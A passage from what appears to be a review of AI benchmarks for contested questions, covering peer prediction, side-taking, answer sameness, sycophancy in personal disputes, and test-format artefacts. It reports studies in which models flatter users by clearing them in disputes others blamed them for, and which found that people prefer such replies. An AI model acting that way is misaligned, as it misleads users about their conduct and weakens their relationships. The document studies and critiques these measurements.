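Qiu and colleagues prove that peer prediction still works approximately when participants start with different beliefs, as long as there are many participants and experts, drawn representatively from one varied population. A hundred versions of one base model would have little of that variety. Their training experiment used four copies of the same Llama model, so it shows that the method can work with similar models on some questions with known answers. It doesn't show what happens when all the models have learned the same falsehood.

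Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by comparing a model's answers with people's answers, as Xu and colleagues do, or with answers from models whose developers used different training data. They can also test the method on questions with known answers that most models get wrong. If the few models that answer correctly score badly, builders have good reason to distrust the method's scores on questions nobody can check.

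Peer prediction also has trouble with conflicts of values. One shopkeeper's answer about the street is a better guide to what other shopkeepers think than to what parents think. In a group of mostly shopkeepers, peer prediction would therefore tend to reward the shopkeepers' view, even if nobody made a mistake or lied.

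## Failures these benchmarks reveal, and errors caused by the test itself

Benchmarks for ill-structured questions have shown that models overreact to irrelevant medical facts, underestimate how divided people are, overrate fluent but worthless arguments and, in groups, often agree too easily. Researchers have also reported that models take sides on questions that divide people, give nearly the same answers as one another, and side with whoever is telling the story. In each of these last three cases, the design of the test accounts for some of the measured failure.

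### Taking sides where people are divided

A model that gives a resident a balanced answer about the main street may still favour one side when it has to choose between two essays. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions with two defensible answers, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Each model took three roles:

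- As an answerer, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As a judge, it either compared two short essays for opposite answers, with a tie allowed, or scored each essay separately from 0 to 10.
- In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

The table gives the percentage of neutral results on 100 questions from the debate site ProCon.org. A neutral result means "debatable" for the answerer, equal scores for essays scored separately, and a tie in the other two columns.

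| Model | Answering | Comparing essays | Scoring essays separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | under 1 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | under 1 | 26 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 30 | 38 |

Radharapu and colleagues alternated which side came first, limited the essays to 100 words, and used another copy of the model to stop an essay from conceding to the other side. Swapping in other models as debaters hardly changed how often a judge declared a tie. Order, length and weak debaters therefore don't explain the drop.

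But the judges had to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so they may have chosen an essay because it was better rather than because of the side it took. When judges scored the essays separately, the two scores differed by only about 1.1 points on average. A stronger test would use several essays for each answer, by different writers, and check whether judges keep choosing the same side. The results do show that balanced answers don't guarantee even-handed judging, at least in these older models. A model trained on such a judge's ratings could learn to favour the same side.

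Neutrality can also be the wrong answer. The benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such a question lacks a consensus. A model that called everything debatable would get a perfect score, so a test like this should include some questions with clear answers.

### Near-identical answers to open-ended requests

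If a council asks several models for ideas about the street, they may all suggest benches, trees and a weekend market. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) measured this sameness with 100 open-ended requests based on real users' requests to a chatbot. It sampled 50 answers to each request from each model, and reports 25 models in detail. An embedding model then turned each answer into a list of numbers. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

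In 79% of cases, answers from the same model to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar any two answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired answers, 0.1 to 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. To find a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, picked out pairs of answers in the original study's data that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief.

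| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, any ideas | about 61% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea, because many pairs with different ideas score that high. But the values in the last row are still two to three times those in the row above, so some of the sameness is real.

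Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. They also calculated the effective number of ideas, which is how many equally common ideas would give the same variety. It was 6.2 across all the answers, some of which listed several metaphors, and 1.9 among the 617 that settled on one. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, though.

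Neither study compares models with people answering the same requests, so neither can show that models are less varied than people. People might choose the river just as often, since it is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but didn't use the results, because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

How similar the answers are also depends on the request. When the prompt included an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the answers most models would give, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that rise could be due to chance. A council that wants more varied suggestions can try rewording its request, but the new answers may differ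 more in phrasing than in the plans they propose.

### Siding with the user in personal disputes

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. It is easy to detect when a model abandons a correct fact to please someone, but harder in a personal dispute, where there is no correct answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead compared models' judgments with those of a community. It used 2,000 personal disputes from the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used, choosing only posts where the community had blamed the poster. On average, the 11 models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

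In two further experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better. User ratings would therefore be a poor standard for a benchmark of personal advice, because sycophantic replies would score higher when the benchmark should mark them down.

The forum's verdict is not a very reliable standard either. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, asked 200 people to judge similar posts. Even when both the forum's top comment and the reply being tested had blamed the poster, participants thought the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. A model that says the poster was not in the wrong may therefore be giving a judgment that some people share, rather than flattering the poster.

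To control for this, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, gave models both sides of a dispute. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They argue that a model with any consistent moral view should support only one side. In 48% of cases, on average, the 11 models told both narrators that they were not in the wrong.

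The control also has faults. Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The main version of the test allows only two verdicts, so a model that would otherwise judge nobody at fault has to clear both narrators. The narrators tell different stories, so two people who each read one might clear both narrators simply because they believed what they read. Giving each story to a separate group of people would show how much of the 48% comes from the differences between the stories.

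Isley and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the narrator. They gave each model the user's own account and a neutral third-person version of the same events. A case scores 1 if the model blames the user more in the third-person version, 0 if it blames the user less, and 0.5 if the verdict stays the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no overall tendency to favour the person asking. The open model Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56. Shifts in opposite directions can also average out to 0.5, so the share of unchanged verdicts would be worth reporting too.

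Smaller models still do badly on the older tests. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before special training, small open models cleared 75.0% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, and cleared both narrators in 62.9% of the paired disputes. Training the models to simulate the other people in the dispute and prefer replies that none of them would veto cut these figures to 34.1% and 26.6%. The paper also tracks how often models wrongly blamed the poster or blamed both narrators. This check is essential because a model that blamed everyone would otherwise look free of sycophancy.

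These results conflict less than they seem to. The recent commercial models may be less sycophantic, but Isley and colleagues also measured something narrower. A third-person version keeps the facts the user chose to include, so a model can pass the test and still rely too much on a one-sided story.

### When a test mistakes tact for flattery

Some measures of sycophancy count how often a reply validates the user's feelings or avoids blunt instructions. A tactful person does the same when delivering bad news. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments to acknowledge the poster's point of view while still saying they were wrong. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher for sycophancy. Participants rated them 1.5 points better than the originals on a seven-point scale, and those who blamed the poster liked them at least as much.

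This is good evidence that such measures penalise a useful skill. But tact and deference overlap somewhat in practice. When the researchers simply told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score on the third-person test rose from 0.47 to 0.56, meaning it now tended to favour the user. When it reached a verdict first and then reworded its reply, the score was 0.48. A benchmark should therefore score verdict and tone separately.

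### Questions that leave no room for "it depends"

If a survey offers only "yes" and "no", every valid answer looks like an opinion, even from a model that would have answered "it depends" if allowed. Adding a neutral option also affects the results, because it makes the model more likely to answer neutrally. Radharapu and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same questions with a neutral option and as open questions without one. The table shows the percentage of neutral answers in each format.

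| Questions | Neutral option | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 97 | 89 |
| ProCon.org debates | 94 | 78 |
| Questions with conflicting evidence online | 85 | 31 |
| Unsolved scientific and other problems | 80 | 31 |
| Personal disputes | 73 | 21 |

GPT-4o was much less neutral when nothing in the question suggested neutrality, so it would seem cautious from the first column alone but opinionated on most of these topics from the second. GPT-4o also sorted the open answers into sides, and it may have counted some hedged answers as taking a side. In the datasets that include human answers, people had no neutral option, so their choices can't be compared with the first column.

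A test's format can also make a model look neutral when it isn't. When the bare words "yes" and "no" replaced the essays for each side, GPT-4o as a judge gave both sides equal scores on 98% of the ProCon.org questions in one version of the test. The scores were equal because it gave nearly every answer the lowest score, as there was nothing in them to judge.

### Order and wording

Radharapu and colleagues alternated the order of the two sides because earlier research had found that models favour options in certain positions. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it can hide a model's bias towards one position. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If "close the street" comes first in half of the runs, the model will choose it half of the time, and its answers will look like those of a town split evenly on the question. Researchers should therefore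 publish the results for each order as well as the average.

Wording is harder to control, because rewording a question can change its meaning. "Should the town close the street to cars?" and "Should the town ban cars from the street?" describe the same policy, so a model giving advice should answer both the same way. "Should the town give the street back to its people?" suggests an answer. A model predicting survey responses, however, should change its prediction if the new wording would change how residents answer. Whether sensitivity to wording is a fault therefore depends on what the benchmark measures.

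### Sound answers that score zero

The scoring rule can also go wrong when the answer is good. Kierans and colleagues gave models passages about moral theories from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In some questions, the model saw an argument's premises and had to supply the conclusion; in others, it had to work back from the conclusion to the premises. A model judge compared the answers with a reference list. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model found. The score combines them:

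F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are both wrong. A model that lists "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong" as two conclusions scores 0, even though together they mean the same thing, because the judge compares one claim at a time and neither matches the reference by itself. A model that lists the right conclusion along with three others has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so it scores 0.4.

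The twelve models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. Kierans and colleagues suspected at first that models were refusing to engage with some of the theories, but Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning showed that it was attempting the task as asked. They then changed the instructions for five models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Asking for a single conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20, because it got no credit when its one guess was wrong.

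When every model received the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09. Format therefore explains part of the low scores but probably not all of the differences between models. Some of the improvement may also come from making the task easier, since the number of premises is a clue. Removing the source passage barely lowered scores and often raised them, so the models had probably learned many of these famous arguments in training. No people took the test, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

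A correlation can mislead when researchers compute it on a selected set of items, because it usually falls when the items are more alike, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that model judges' ratings correlated less with people's when the answers were of similar quality. They conclude that the judges handle such answers poorly, but the correlation could have fallen just because the answers were more alike.

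Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 0.6, and the errors in a model's ratings have a variance of 0.4, the same as one person's. The model's ratings then have a correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings of 25 people. If researchers keep only answers of similar quality, so that the variance in true quality falls to 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.29, although the model's errors are no larger. Reporting the average size of the model's errors on both sets would show whether its ratings had become less accurate.

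### Telling the two apart

Suppose a model recommends closing the main street in 80% of its answers, and researchers want to know whether it really favours closure. Six checks would help:

1. **Repeat the question.** Small samples are noisy, so use about 200 runs of each version of the question. If the answers are fairly evenly split, the typical chance difference is then about 5 percentage points.
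2. **Reword it.** Use several neutral wordings, and have people confirm that they mean the same thing.
3. **Reorder the options.** If support for closure drops from 80% to 30% when the option moves to second place, much of the apparent preference comes from its position.
4. **Allow "it depends".** Run the question with and without this option, and report both results.
5. **Ask in free text.** Have people sort the replies without knowing which prompt produced them, and let them mark a reply as balanced but leaning one way.
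6. **Put people through the same format.** If residents also choose a side when they can't answer "it depends", the format may explain why the model does.

A preference that persists across all six checks is probably the model's own. A preference that appears in only one format can still do harm if people use the model in that format. For example, a model judge that favours the first essay is biased in every comparison where the order stays fixed, even if its free-text answers are balanced.

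The checks can't correct for everything, because each design has its own blind spots. The table lists the main designs and the most useful control for each.

| Test design | Failure it can detect | Failure it misses | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel credit | Answers that few experts would give | Mistakes that the panel shares | Popular answers spread over the whole scale |
| Comparing response distributions | Predictions that understate disagreement | Memorised survey results | Surveys unpublished when training ended |
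| Agreement with human raters | Ratings further from the group's than a typical member's | Biases that the raters share | A second, independent panel |
| Expert ratings of arguments | Failure to recognise weak arguments | Reliance on style | Several raters per argument, and errors inserted into good arguments |
| Rubrics for moral reasoning | Missing considerations | Long lists with no real weighing | Cases with irrelevant details |
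| Discourse quality scores | Insults and unsupported demands | Polite talk that changes nobody's reasoning | Surveys before and after the discussion |
| Deliberative Reason Index | Preferences that don't fit the group's shared considerations | Bad reasoning that the whole group shares | Shuffled answers and a measure of diversity |
| Discussions among models | False consensus | Drift that looks like persuasion | Sealed monologues and different speaking orders |
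| Opinion change after a chatbot conversation | Influence unlike that of a balanced discussion | Shifts in a poor direction that the earlier poll shares | A conversation on an unrelated topic |
| Consistency checks | Contradictions | Consistent but absurd beliefs | Human review of the rules for consistency |
| Mirrored prompts | Unequal help for opposing sides | Equal treatment of true and false claims | Neutral questions about the facts |
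| Peer prediction | Uninformative answers | Mistakes that the respondents share | Answers from people or independently trained models |
| Questions without a consensus | Taking sides | Calling everything debatable | Some questions with clear answers |
| Similarity of open-ended answers | Repeated ideas | Varied but poor ideas | Human answers to the same requests |
| Both sides of a personal dispute | Verdicts that favour whoever is asking | Blaming everyone | A third-person version and a "nobody is at fault" option |
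| Reconstructing arguments | Failure to connect premises and conclusions | Recall that looks like reasoning | New arguments, and credit for conclusions split into parts |
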